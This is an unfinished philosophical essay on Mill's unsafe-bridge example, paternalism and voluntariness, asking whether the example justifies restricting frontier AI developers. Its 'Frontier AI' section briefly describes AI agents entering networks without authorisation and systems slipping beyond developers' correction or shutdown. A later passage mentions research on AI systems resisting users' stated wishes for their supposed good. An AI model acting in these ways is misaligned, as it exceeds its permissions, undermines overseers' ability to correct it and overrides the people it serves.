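# Mill's unsafe-bridge example and why it fits frontier AI poorly

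## Mill's harm principle and the question of AI restrictions

The unsafe-bridge example appears in the last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that anyone who sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe may seize him and turn him back if there is no time to warn him. Philosophers and legal scholars still use the example to discuss when people may stop someone for his own protection.

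Mill's unsafe-bridge example is a poor fit for the question of whether a government that takes individual liberty seriously may stop a company from building or releasing a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system before the system has hurt anyone. Mill's traveller endangers himself, whereas an AI company may endanger a great many people who have not agreed to the danger. Mill's general rule about coercion, along with a few terms that later writers have built around it, helps explain why this difference matters so much.

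### The harm principle

Mill (1806–1873), an English philosopher and economist, thought that his contemporaries judged government interference by personal preference rather than by any consistent test. Some called for it whenever they saw a good to be done, while others would put up with almost any evil rather than give the state another task. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* he offers a single rule, now known as the harm principle, that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. It may not coerce him just because doing so would benefit his own body or character. Other people may reason with him, plead with him or try to persuade him, but they may not force him or punish him if he goes his own way.

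Mill applies the harm principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties, because he feared a majority that enforces its tastes through disapproval as much as one that does so through the courts. He excludes children, along with whole peoples he calls "barbarians", for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it improved them. Few readers now accept the second exclusion. He bases the principle ultimately on utility rather than abstract right, and he understands utility broadly as the permanent interests of human beings who can develop and improve.

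Chapter V of *On Liberty* opens by dividing Mill's doctrine into two maxims. The first is that a person is not accountable to society for actions that concern nobody's interests but his own. The second is that he is accountable for actions that damage the interests of others, and that society may punish him, by law or by opinion, if it judges that its protection requires this. In the previous chapter, *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, Mill had already written that for actions of the first kind there should be "perfect freedom, legal and social, to do the action and stand the ...".

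Under Mill's principle, society may coerce someone only if their conduct causes harm, or probable harm, to other people (Tuzet, 2025). Mill himself writes of "damage, or probability of damage", so a danger can count before it has injured anyone.

Harm to others does not by itself justify interference, however. Mill's example is a competitive examination. Whoever comes first takes something from everyone who comes lower. The losers have real cause for disappointment, but nobody thinks the state should protect them from it. Society does better by letting people compete and intervening only against fraud, treachery or force. Mill treats trade similarly. A merchant who sells to the public affects other people's interests, so his conduct falls within society's jurisdiction. Mill still favours free trade because it gives buyers cheaper and better goods, and he explicitly separates this argument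 from the one for individual liberty. He also says that rules protecting workers in dangerous occupations are legitimate in principle. A company therefore cannot answer every regulation by citing the first maxim. The second maxim allows society to consider interfering, but society must still ask whether that would do more good than leaving people alone.

Scholars disagree about how far the second maxim reaches. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* sets out two readings. On Brown's 1972 reading, society may interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful. On Lyons's 1979 reading, society may also interfere with conduct that causes no harm, such as refusing to help somebody, if the interference prevents harm. Mark Tunick defended the narrower reading in 2024, arguing that only this reading can explain why Mill resisted legal interference with prostitutes. The dispute could matter for AI if, for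 example, a criminal uses a company's model to attack a power station. On the narrower reading, the company can at least try to argue that the criminal did the harm and that it merely sold a tool. On the wider reading, that argument does not settle whether society may interfere, because it is enough that restraining the company would have prevented the attack.

### Why consent decides whose business a risk is

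Conduct is self-regarding when its direct effects fall on the person who acts, or on others only with their free and informed consent. It is other-regarding when it harms, or risks harming, people who have not consented. The word "direct" is needed because almost everything a person does affects somebody else. A man who ruins his health worries his family, and if that worry made his conduct other-regarding, the first maxim would protect almost nothing.

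Consent can make an act count as self-regarding even when it physically injures another person. *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air. Imagine a tobacco factory whose cigarettes damage its customers' lungs and whose chimney smoke damages the lungs of the people next door. A doctor might not be able to tell the injuries apart. But the customers know what cigarettes do and buy them anyway (leaving aside the smoke that others in the room breathe in), while the neighbours never agreed to breathe the factory's smoke and cannot escape it by declining to buy anything. The sale is therefore a matter between the factory and its customers, while the pollution is a public concern.

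Mill's text supports this distinction. Late in chapter V, he argues that if one person may run his own life, several people may settle by agreement whatever concerns them jointly, provided that it concerns "no persons but themselves". The proviso excludes agreements that affect third parties, meaning here people who are exposed to a risk but neither take the action nor have agreed to it. The factory and its customers can agree about cigarettes, but their agreement gives them no authority over the air next door.

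This consent has to be free and informed. If the factory hides what it knows about cancer, its customers have agreed to smoke but not to the actual risk, so their position is closer to the neighbours' than it appears.

A person's record can also make an act a matter for the law. Mill thought that ordinary drunkenness was no concern of the law, but he would have let it penalise a man once convicted of violence while drunk merely for getting drunk again, because there was now more risk to other people and more evidence of that risk.

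### Paternalism, soft and hard

Paternalism means interfering with a person against his will for his own good. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: one party limits another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes the other will be better off. Each condition raises difficulties. For example, a wife who hides her sleeping pills from her suicidal husband acts for his good and without his consent, but it is not obvious that she limits his liberty.

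Soft paternalism permits interference with a self-endangering choice only when the choice is uninformed or otherwise not voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism at least sometimes permits interference even when the person knows the danger and chooses freely. Both definitions depend on voluntariness, which is a matter of degree. A choice is more voluntary the more informed and uncoerced it is, and the less impaired the person's judgment.

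Readers from economics or public policy may know "soft paternalism" in another sense. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024), a paper on health data in England, follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in using the phrase for measures that steer people but leave them free to choose, as a satellite navigation system does. The older sense applies to the bridge, since seizing a man by the arm does not leave him free to choose.

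Whether a law is paternalist depends on the reason for it, and the person it restrains need not be the person it protects. A ban on cigarette manufacture restrains the manufacturer, who may not smoke, but it is paternalist because it protects customers from a risk they have accepted. Likewise, a law that stops a company from offering an AI product because informed adults might use it to harm themselves is paternalist, even though it penalizes no users. If the legislature stops the company because the product endangers strangers, the law is not paternalist, and Mill's objection to paternalism does not apply. Many laws will have both kinds of reason behind them, so one has to ask whether the reasons that concern other people would be enough by themselves.

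### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, code and other data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The same model can draft a contract, look for flaws in software and answer questions about chemistry. Developers also run such models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few organisations can afford the computing power needed for training at the frontier, so the developers are a small group of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Restrictions on these companies might include compulsory testing, limits on who may use a model, or an order to stop training or releasing one. Such restrictions are meant to prevent roughly three kinds of danger. The first is misuse,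 such as using a model to help break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. The second is a system acting outside its instructions, such as an agent entering a network without authorisation. The third is loss of control, in which the developers can no longer correct a system or shut it down. People disagree a great deal about how likely loss of control is.

In all of these cases, the victims may be people who have never used the model or even heard of the company. The public case for regulation has been based on harm of this scale for some years. While the European Union's AI Act was still moving towards negotiation, Sharadin (2023) argued in a Hong Kong Free Press opinion piece that advanced AI should be regulated because it can cause serious and possibly catastrophic harm. On its face, this argument falls under Mill's second maxim.

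### Why anyone would reach for the bridge

Mill's harm principle already covers danger to others, but an advocate of AI restrictions still has a use for his unsafe-bridge example. The worst outcomes have not happened, so a company can reply that the state should wait until the company has actually injured someone. Mill gives this reply some support. He warns that governments abuse their power to prevent wrongs far more easily than their power to punish them, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some offence easier to commit. Someone who wants a liberal justification for stopping a developer therefore wants a case in which Mill still approves of force before any damage is done, and the bridge example, which comes shortly after this warning, is such a case.

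Chapter V of *On Liberty* gives two cases in which early intervention is justified. In the first, a person is evidently preparing to commit a crime, and others may stop him before he does. This does not fit an AI company, which is not plotting against anyone and would be as appalled by a catastrophe as everybody else. In the second, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. Essential Scholars (2023) note in an introduction to Mill that this example belongs to his discussion of guarding against accidents. An AI catastrophe would usually be an accident too, from the developer's point of view. The bridge is also Mill's plainest case of justified early force. Mill says that turning the man back hardly infringes his liberty, which helps advocates of AI restrictions, because the restrictions would then seem to sacrifice none of what liberals care about most.

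Published discussions use the example for other purposes. Two of them concern a traveller who is a danger to herself. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a paper on information and paternalism, treats the intervention as a response only to the traveller's ignorance. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* presents a version in which the traveller cannot read the warning signs because she does not speak the local language.

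Work on AI, liberty and paternalism has likewise tended to focus on users. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites Mill in asking when an AI system may, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, discusses AI-powered "Choice Engines" that would help consumers with poor information or biased judgment. He allows that these tools might also consider costs to other people, but he mainly discusses the costs that consumers impose on their future selves.

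A search of the web and research preprints in October 2026 found no publication that uses the bridge to justify restrictions on AI developers. The search was brief and excluded news coverage, so somebody may well have made the argument in print. The version examined here is a reconstruction, not a particular author's. In this argument, a frontier developer is heading for a disaster that it does not see or does not take seriously enough. It does not want the disaster, any more than Mill's traveller wants to fall into the river, and warnings will not work in the time available. On this view, the state may therefore stop the developer without taking away any liberty that the developer has reason to miss.

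## The man at the unsafe bridge: what Mill permits

The argument for stopping an AI developer early relies on Mill's claim that turning the traveller back hardly infringes his liberty. But in the next sentence, Mill limits this claim so heavily that, on most unsafe bridges, an officer could only warn people.

### Crime and accident

Mill introduces the unsafe bridge while discussing laws against selling poisons. These laws restrict the buyer, so he asks how far government may invade liberty to prevent crimes or accidents. He calls this a question about the "functions of police", using "police" in an older sense that covers public safety generally.

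Mill deals with crime first. If people used poison only for murder, he says, the state could rightly ban its manufacture and sale. But people also buy it for useful purposes, and a ban would affect those buyers too. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, imagines a buyer who may be planning to murder his wife or may just want to keep insects off his plants. Mill turns next to accidents, using the bridge as his example.

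Mill needs a different justification for stopping each man. If Riley's buyer does mean to kill his wife, he knows what he wants, so stopping him interferes with his liberty. The interference is justified because it saves his wife. Warning him that the poison is deadly would be pointless, since he is counting on it. The traveller threatens nobody, so Mill cannot appeal to harm to others and argues instead that the traveller loses nothing he wanted. That argument holds only while the traveller is unaware of the danger, so a warning can end the officer's authority to stop him, though it could never end the authority to stop the murderer.

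### The conditions for using force

Mill gives the permission to "either a public officer or any one else", so a passing farmer has as much right to grab the traveller as a constable does. Mill writes that they "might" seize him, so they are permitted to do so but not required to.

Mill requires that the bridge has been "ascertained to be unsafe", so somebody must have found this out, perhaps by inspecting the timbers or seeing a cart fall through the planks. A passer-by's feeling that the bridge looks old would not be enough. Mill does not say how good the evidence must be or who must have gathered it. He also does not consider a traveller who knows more than the officer, such as a carpenter who has just repaired the bridge.

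Force is permitted only if there is also no time to warn the man. If a shout would reach him, the officer must shout instead. Force substitutes for the warning only until the officer has hold of the man, because then there is time to talk. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, accordingly describes the example as holding someone back long enough to warn him. Mill's own phrase, "turn him back", sounds more final, but the difference hardly matters when the man wants to stay dry and the bridge is sure to collapse, since he will turn round by himself once he hears the warning.

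Finally, Mill assumes that the man "does not desire to fall into the river". The officer cannot know this about a stranger. He presumes it, perhaps wrongly, because nearly everyone who steps onto a bridge is trying to reach the other side.

### Why the traveller loses no "real" liberty

Mill says that liberty "consists in doing what one desires". The traveller wants to cross the bridge, and the officer stops him. But he wants to cross in order to reach the far bank, and on this bridge he would fall before he got there. Mill does not deny that stopping him is an interference, but he writes that there is no "real infringement" because the man loses nothing he cares about.

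This kind of argument is easy to abuse. If officials may decide what a man truly desires, whatever he says or does, they can describe almost any restraint as giving him what he wants. The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, a generation after Mill, built a political theory on a similar idea. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Bosanquet, Bernard*, he distinguished the "actual" will, what we desire at the moment, from the "real" will, what would wholly satisfy us. He thought the state morally justified because its laws reinforce the real will. *On Liberty and the Real Will*, a 1970 article in *Philosophy*, opens with Mill's sentence about the bridge.

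Mill's claim about the traveller is much more modest than Bosanquet's theory. Not wanting to fall into a river is an ordinary desire, and the man can confirm or deny it within a minute. The philosopher C. L. Ten makes this contact with the person's own wishes a general requirement. In a chapter of his 1980 book on Mill, available online as The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, he argues that interference of this kind must promote a person's good as that person defines it. ("Weak" paternalism is Ten's term for soft paternalism.)

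Many writers treat the bridge as a case where Mill allowed paternalism. Saunders instead restates the harm principle so that society may interfere only to prevent harm to which the sufferer has not consented, even if he is about to inflict it on himself. The traveller has not consented to a fall, so this version permits stopping him. Riley reaches much the same result by defining harm as injury suffered against one's wishes. Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, classes the bridge as soft paternalism, though he calls Mill's paternalism as a whole "elastic" because he thinks Mill went much further on marriage and divorce. Despite their different labels, all three think that the officer may stop a traveller who does not know the danger but must let an informed one take a risk.

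### When the officer may only warn

However, Mill argues that when there is "only a danger of mischief" and no certainty of it, only the traveller can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. Mill concludes that other people should warn him but not stop him.

Mill does not explain why certainty matters so much, but the reason is fairly clear. A man who wants to reach the other side has nothing to weigh up if the bridge is sure to fall. If it will probably hold, whether crossing is worth the danger depends on how badly he wants to get across. The officer may know more than he does about the bridge, but not about his reasons for crossing. Ten gives the example of people who say that mountaineering is worth its risks but driving without a seat belt is not. He suspects that they admire climbing and see no point in going without a belt. Some drivers may dislike belts far more than these critics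 suppose, so the critics end up judging the drivers' risks by their own values.

Mill makes exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and someone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly. A man absorbed in grief, for instance, might hear every word of the warning without taking it in. Ten similarly observes that grief, distress or severe strain can leave a person aware of the consequences but unable to appreciate what they mean. Warning such people is not enough, so the officer may hold them for longer.

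Mill then applies the same reasoning to poison. He says the law may require sellers to label it because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous.

Mill's rule is awkward when the bridge is risky but not certain to fall and there is no time to warn the traveller. Read literally, Mill allows only a warning here, and a warning is impossible. Riley sensibly suggests that the officer may hold the traveller briefly, tell him about the risk, and let him decide, because the officer can't otherwise find out whether he already knows the risk and accepts it. Cohen-Almagor also allows the officer to stop a person whom he suspects of not knowing the risk. Stopping him goes slightly beyond what Mill wrote, but it fits his reasoning, since a person who has never heard of a risk cannot have judged it worth taking.

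### A doctor and a one-in-ten bridge

Suppose engineers have examined a footbridge and concluded that it will give way on one crossing in ten. A doctor is running towards it to reach a patient on the other side. Using the next bridge would delay her by forty minutes. She is alone and nobody is underneath, so the separate question of danger to others does not arise. A police officer is standing nearby, but the river is too loud for her to hear him shout.

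Mill permits the man to catch the woman by the arm, because she may not have considered the 10% chance of falling. He may hold her only long enough to tell her about it. If the river were quiet enough for her to hear him call out, he would not be permitted to touch her.

Once she has heard him, the decision is hers. Suppose her patient has an 80% chance of surviving if she arrives at once, 30% if she goes the long way round, and 20% if she never arrives. If she has a 90% chance of getting across the bridge, trying it gives the patient a 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, chance of survival. Crossing raises the patient's chances from 30% to 74%, but she runs a 10% risk of falling and perhaps drowning. If the patient only has a sprained wrist, she runs the same risk just to arrive forty minutes earlier.

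The officer sees the same woman running toward the same bridge in both cases. Even if she gave him all the figures, he could not learn from them how much danger a doctor ought to accept for a patient. Mill leaves that judgment to her. The officer has to let go of her even if the patient has only a sprained wrist, although he may tell her she is being foolish.

The officer might wonder whether she is too excited to think, since she is out of breath and obviously worried. But if she can repeat the odds back to him and explain why she is going anyway, she is using her judgment, even in a hurry. If he could treat her disagreement as proof of excitement, he could hold anyone who disagreed with him for as long as he liked.

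Suppose that as soon as the officer grabs the doctor, she says she already knew about the bridge. Ten discusses a traveller who condemns the interference in this way. He argues that the first seizure was still justified, provided that nobody knew at the time that the traveller would object, but that any further interference would be wrong. So the officer must let the doctor go, and he owes her no more than an apology for the delay.

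The officer can still reasonably ask exactly what she knew. She may have heard that the bridge was rickety and guessed that one crossing in a thousand would end badly. If so, she did not know the actual risk, and he can tell her in five seconds. If she comes back the next evening, he cannot seize her again on the ground that she might be unaware of the danger, because he has already told her about it, unless he has since learned something she may not know, such as a finding by engineers that the bridge would fail on every second crossing.

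### If the bridge is certain to fall

Neither of Mill's sentences covers a traveller who knows that the bridge will collapse and wants to step onto it anyway. In the first, Mill assumes that the man does not want to fall, and the second is about harm that is possible but not certain. The traveller might be suicidal, a strong swimmer who does not mind getting wet, or a father who hopes to throw a rope to his child before the bridge collapses.

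Mill's other writings do not settle the matter. According to the entry *John Stuart Mill* in The Ethics of Suicide, a University of Utah archive, Mill never directly discussed the ethics of suicide, or whether others may prevent it when the person is competent and uncoerced. He was almost certainly aware of the question, since a close friend and one of his brothers had both killed themselves. Suicide was also a crime in England at the time, yet even when he writes about poison, he considers only its use against other people. The philosopher Elijah Millgram suggests that Mill avoided the subject because the debate was so fierce that taking either side would have driven readers away from his main arguments.

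Ten answers that ignorance justifies a temporary restriction, but that a traveller who knows the danger and persists should be free to cross. Ten does not treat certain collapse as a separate case. But weak paternalism does not justify holding a clear-headed traveller who knows the bridge will fall, however terrible the result, because nothing is wrong with the way he decided. The officer may therefore seize him only once, to make sure that he knows.

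Riley disagrees, at least about Mill's own view. On his reading, Mill leaves the informed traveller free only "as long as self-injury is not a certainty", and Riley thinks Mill was inclined to stop a man from killing himself on a condemned bridge. Mill may have believed that such a man must be delirious or otherwise unable to reflect. He may also have thought that suicide defeats the purpose of liberty, which is to let people develop themselves. Mill similarly argues that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. Riley recognizes that the comparison is imperfect, because only the slave can later change his mind and be held against his will. He allows that a follower of Mill could perhaps accept a competent person's choice to die if he had no other options, for instance because he was terminally ill.

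Mill's wording supports Riley, since Mill restricts the rule about warnings to cases without certainty. But Ten's answer fits better with Mill's reason for using force. If liberty consists in doing what one desires, then stopping a man who knows he will fall and still wants to go on is a real infringement of his liberty. On Ten's view, certainty still matters as evidence of what the traveller knows. Almost anyone who steps onto a bridge that is sure to collapse must be unaware that it will, so the officer can seize him with some confidence. If the chance of collapse is one in ten, the officer should be less confident, because plenty of people would knowingly take that risk for a good enough reason. And if a traveller says he knows the bridge will fall, the officer has good grounds to spend longer checking whether he is delirious or in despair before letting him go.

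## The man who knows the danger and still wants to cross

Ten would let an informed traveller step onto a bridge that is sure to collapse, whereas Riley thinks Mill would probably have stopped him. This traveller marks the border between soft and hard paternalism because he already knows everything a warning could tell him. Anyone who still wants to stop him has to argue that his own good justifies overriding his decision.

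Gerald Dworkin uses the bridge example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. His walker speaks only Japanese, so nobody on the bank can warn him that the bridge is damaged. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows. If he knows and wants to kill himself, Dworkin writes that on this view he "must be allowed to proceed", though a hard paternalist might still stop him.

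Mill's officer has no time to warn the walker. Dworkin's officer may have plenty of time but shares no language with the walker, so he may have to hold him until somebody finds an interpreter, which could take an hour. This is still soft paternalism as long as the officer is trying to learn what the walker knows.

### Feinberg's rule

The distinction between soft and hard paternalism comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In "Legal Paternalism" (1971), he argued that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when the state must step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, grouped the article with other recent attempts to reject or hedge Mill's principle. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg made the rule part of a general theory of what the state may criminalize. He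 thought Mill would have accepted it.

The rule depends on what counts as voluntary. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) explains that, on Feinberg's account, a choice is less than fully voluntary if it results from coercion, a relevant factual mistake, faulty reasoning or an emotional state that prevents clear thought, or if the person has not considered it carefully. Very few choices pass all these tests. The doctor running to her patient is agitated and has thought about the bridge for perhaps ten seconds. If only fully voluntary choices were safe from interference, an officer could stop almost any dangerous act.

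Feinberg therefore requires only that a choice be voluntary enough. The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be before other people are obliged not to interfere.

One reason to accept such a sliding standard is that an officer can make two kinds of mistake. He can hold a traveller who has already thought the matter through, which wastes some of her time, or release one who hasn't and who may die as a result. A longer drop makes the second mistake much worse without affecting the first, so he has reason to check more carefully.

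### A hiker, a drunk and a man who wants to die

Suppose a hiker comes to a plank bridge over a knee-deep stream. A ranger tells her that some planks are rotten, but she is tired and barely listening, and she shrugs and keeps walking. The worst likely outcome is wet boots, so her choice is voluntary enough for him to respect. If the same planks crossed a sixty-metre gorge, the ranger could justifiably hold her by the sleeve until he was sure she had understood the warning. Once she told him that she understood and would rather risk the planks than walk nine miles back, he would have to let go, even if he would choose the walk himself.

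Suppose a man leaves a pub and heads for the gorge. He listens to the ranger's warning, repeats it word for word and says that nothing can kill him. He has the information but is too drunk to use it. The ranger might let him cross the stream, where he would only get wet, but may detain him at the gorge until morning.

Feinberg discusses a similar case, in which a drunk and ill-informed man agrees to someone else's very dangerous proposal. Others may block the arrangement that night. The next morning, sober and fully informed, he agrees to it again. Feinberg concludes that soft paternalism now supplies "no further grounds" for restraint. The harm principle gives no reason to stop the proposer either, because he no longer wrongs the man who accepts. Likewise, if the drinker comes back to the gorge sober the next morning and still wants to cross, the ranger must let him, even though a fall would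 be just as dangerous.

Feinberg also denies that the state may punish the drinker for trying. He allows other measures against nonvoluntary self-harm, such as temporary restraining orders and civil commitment, but thinks that protecting such a person is never a good reason to threaten him with criminal penalties.

The standard is highest for a man who intends to die, because no harm is graver or harder to reverse. Feinberg imagines a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs and suddenly, in a frenzy, picks up a knife to kill himself. Others may stop him, because the frenzied desire is not his "real choice". The phrase resembles Bosanquet's "real" will, but Feinberg relies on how the desire arose, so he does not need a theory of what would wholly satisfy the man.

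Most cases are less obvious than this one. Dworkin suggests that people who know they are prone to depression would all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide, so that others could check whether they were depressed and try to treat them. This could reasonably take much longer than a night. But if the person then makes a voluntary choice, soft paternalists must respect it.

The officer must therefore be willing to accept some answers. If he treats the wish to die as proof of illness, he will in effect be enforcing a ban on suicide. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, quotes Mill similarly complaining that courts in lunacy proceedings pried into the details of people's daily lives and took anything unusual as evidence of insanity. Someone with a painful terminal illness, who has considered his decision for months and whose doctors find no depression,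 should be able to satisfy the officer.

### Whether soft paternalism is paternalism

Feinberg kept the term "soft paternalism" only because other writers already used it. He would have preferred "soft anti-paternalism", and wrote that his view was "really no kind of paternalism at all". He thought a choice produced by ignorance or drink is not truly the person's own, so protecting him from it is like protecting him from somebody else.

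Other writers define paternalism in a way that excludes the bridge case. Feinberg reports that Arneson counted a restriction as paternalist only if it went against the person's will, and so did not count shoving an unaware man out of the path of a runaway truck. Mabsout (2021) notes in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist* that the philosopher Danny Scoccia takes the same view of Mill's traveller, since the officer does what the traveller would have wanted.

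This is convincing for a traveller who thanks the officer afterwards, but much less so for the drunk who is shouting at the ranger to let go. The ranger is restraining him against his will for his own good, which in ordinary English is paternalism, even if it is justified. The choice of word makes little practical difference here, since Feinberg would hold the same people as Dworkin's soft paternalist and release them at the same point.

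Feinberg calls the position that really does exclude all paternalism "hard anti-paternalism". Someone who holds it may refuse to interfere with certain choices even when she knows they are not voluntary. Arneson thinks Feinberg dismisses this view too quickly. Feinberg compares a person's authority over his own life to a nation's sovereignty, and Arneson points out that sovereign nations may base their policies on delusions. Nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop its government from acting on a false economic theory. If personal sovereignty works the same way, the ranger should let the drunk go.

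Arneson does not hold this view, but uses it to argue that Feinberg defends only "personal sovereignty lite". The comparison is a weak objection to stopping Mill's traveller, who is trying to reach the far bank and does not know that he will fail. It is a stronger objection in Arneson's example of a man who impulsively races his car along a foggy, winding road. The man has not considered the risk carefully, but he is proud of being impulsive and would stand by his choice even if it turned out badly. Feinberg therefore cannot easily say that the choice belongs to somebody else.

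### When a voluntary choice is a terrible one

Arneson disagrees with Feinberg mainly about choices that pass the test. In the 1980 article he tried to defend something close to hard anti-paternalism, but he now considers that attempt neither consistent nor successful. In the later essay he argues that hard paternalism is sometimes justified.

Arneson's central example is Tom, a young man who has suffered a disappointment. Perhaps he lost a job to a rival, or somebody else adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. Tom decides to kill himself to express his displeasure. He is not mentally ill, and he knows he would get over the disappointment if he lived, but he does not care. By Feinberg's standard his choice may be voluntary enough, in which case nobody may stop him by force. Arneson thinks a theory with this result has gone badly wrong.

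Arneson instead proposes that people hold their lives somewhat as trustees hold property, with a duty not to throw them away for frivolous reasons. When someone fails in this duty badly enough, coercion may be justified. But continued life offers very little to a dying patient whose severe pain doctors cannot relieve. Arneson would let her die and stop Tom, whereas Feinberg must protect both equally from force.

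A soft paternalist can reply that an officer would not have this description of Tom. He would meet a distressed young man threatening suicide over a rabbit, and would have good reason to doubt that the choice was voluntary. The sliding standard would then allow a long delay, during which Tom would probably lose interest in dying. In practice this answers much of the objection. But the officer may not prolong the delay merely to outlast Tom's mood. Once he is satisfied that Tom's choice is voluntary enough, he must release him, even though Tom would later be grateful to have been stopped. Feinberg gives the present self authority over the future one, just as he would let young adults take up smoking although they know that older smokers tend to regret it.

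When a protective law seems plainly sensible, Feinberg also looks for a reason for it that is not paternalist. One example is a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Without it, some walkers would wear brown without thinking, so their risk would not be voluntary. Public hospitals would have to treat the wounded, and hunters would suffer for having shot somebody. Arneson removes these reasons one at a time, supposing that every walker knows the danger and carries insurance, and that the hunters feel no remorse. He still finds the law obviously sensible. Readers who do not share that reaction have little reason to change their minds. Arneson also accepts that arguments from examples seldom settle questions of policy, because real laws are blunt and officials misapply them.

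Arneson adds that a ban on hard paternalism mainly benefits people who already choose well. Some people have poorer judgment through no fault of their own, and they tend to end up worse off, so they have the most to gain from sensible restrictions. But officials would have to decide which restrictions were sensible. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place, and people with poor judgment would suffer most from such errors.

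I think Arneson argues successfully against the claim that a person's own good can never outweigh his voluntary choice. It is hard to see why a tiny interference could never be justified to prevent an enormous loss. But this supports exceptions for extreme cases, and Arneson himself does not conclude that paternalism is generally desirable, only that it can be acceptable and is sometimes required.

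### Where the line falls

Szerletics criticizes the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Voluntariness is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and he argues that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Feinberg's sliding standard makes this harder, because officials must also judge how grave a harm is and how far to raise the threshold in response.

Replacing voluntariness with autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to govern her own life, does not help much, because philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. Some look only at how a person reaches a decision, while others also consider what she decides or her social conditions. Szerletics mentions a woman under the Taliban who seems to accept a subordinate role in her family. She may count as autonomous on one theory and not on another, so whether interfering with her is soft or hard paternalism depends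 on the official's theory of autonomy.

The law of mental capacity has similar problems. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision for himself if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. These abilities come in degrees and vary with the decision and the help available. Szerletics suggests that supporting someone through a decision may be better than taking it away from him. Dworkin's walker is a simple example, since an interpreter would help him more than being held longer by the officer.

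Szerletics does not intend his argument as a defence of hard paternalism, and it does not show that the distinction is useless. Feinberg, writing about how to separate easy rescues from unreasonably difficult ones, says that the law is full of such lines and that most of them have proved manageable. The same reply works reasonably well here. The traveller who has never heard of the damage and the doctor who can repeat the odds and explain her decision are clearly on opposite sides of the line. Szerletics's objection matters most for people such as the drunk who is sobering up, where two careful officers might disagree about when to let him go.

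### Mill as a soft paternalist in another sense

Mabsout, an economist, also calls Mill a soft paternalist, but in the economists' sense of someone who favours measures that leave people free to choose. He wants to correct writers on behavioural economics, both supporters and critics of paternalism, who treat Mill as an opponent of all such measures.

Mabsout finds five limits on Mill's principle. Mill allows people to advise and persuade one another, and he allows society to act when someone's self-destructive habits harm their dependents. He excludes people without their full powers of reflection and societies where free discussion has not developed. He also permits seizing the person at the bridge, and he does not protect a contract to become a slave. Mabsout thinks these limits are too many to be mere exceptions, and concludes that Mill made liberty subordinate to utility.

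Some of these supposed exceptions are consistent with the harm principle, which restricts coercion, not advice, and expressly allows society to prevent harm to dependants. Mabsout's claim that Mill would have welcomed warnings and labels is better supported, since Mill favoured labelling poisons. Seizing the man at the bridge, however, is soft paternalism only in Feinberg's sense.

Mabsout also suggests that Mill would have suspended his principle for people acting in the heat of the moment, whose judgment has proved unreliable in experiments. This fits Mill's remark about "excitement or absorption" if it covers only states that seriously impair reflection. If every predictable bias counted, the officer could stop almost any traveller. But Mill thinks that anyone with a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience" should live in his own way, even if it is not the best way.

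### When the permission ends

Under soft paternalism, the officer may use force for the traveller's sake, but only until the traveller's choice is informed and voluntary enough. The traveller can therefore end that permission himself by showing that he knows the danger and is fit to judge it. He does not have to persuade the officer that crossing is a good idea.

The farther the man might fall, the surer the officer must be that his choice is voluntary. Once the officer is sure enough, though, the danger is not a separate reason to keep holding him. If the officer still refuses to let go, Feinberg would call him a hard paternalist, and he then needs an argument like Arneson's.

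But the officer might have a reason to stop the traveller that does not concern the traveller's own good. Suppose a family is picnicking under the bridge, and the planks will land on them if it gives way. If the traveller shows that he is sober, knows the odds and accepts them, he has answered every question the officer could ask for his own sake, but the family has not agreed to the risk.

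## A driver who takes passengers over the unsafe bridge

An officer could ask a family picnicking under the bridge to move before the traveller crosses. Passengers in a vehicle are worse off, because they go wherever the driver takes them.

Suppose a night coach carrying forty sleeping passengers comes to a bridge that, according to the engineers who inspected it, fails on one crossing in a hundred. Using a sound bridge upstream would add an hour to the journey. The driver has read the engineers' findings and would rather take the risk than lose the hour. An officer steps into the road and signals the coach to stop.

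If the coach were empty, the officer would ask the driver whether he knew about the bridge. Once the driver repeated the odds, the officer would step aside, because he may not use force for the driver's own sake when the driver knows the danger and is fit to judge it.

### Why the driver's answer is not enough

If the driver has forty passengers asleep behind him, he can still truthfully tell the officer that he accepts the risk. But he has accepted it only for himself, and the passengers would be in danger too. They slept through the officer's warning, so they know no more about the bridge than they did before.

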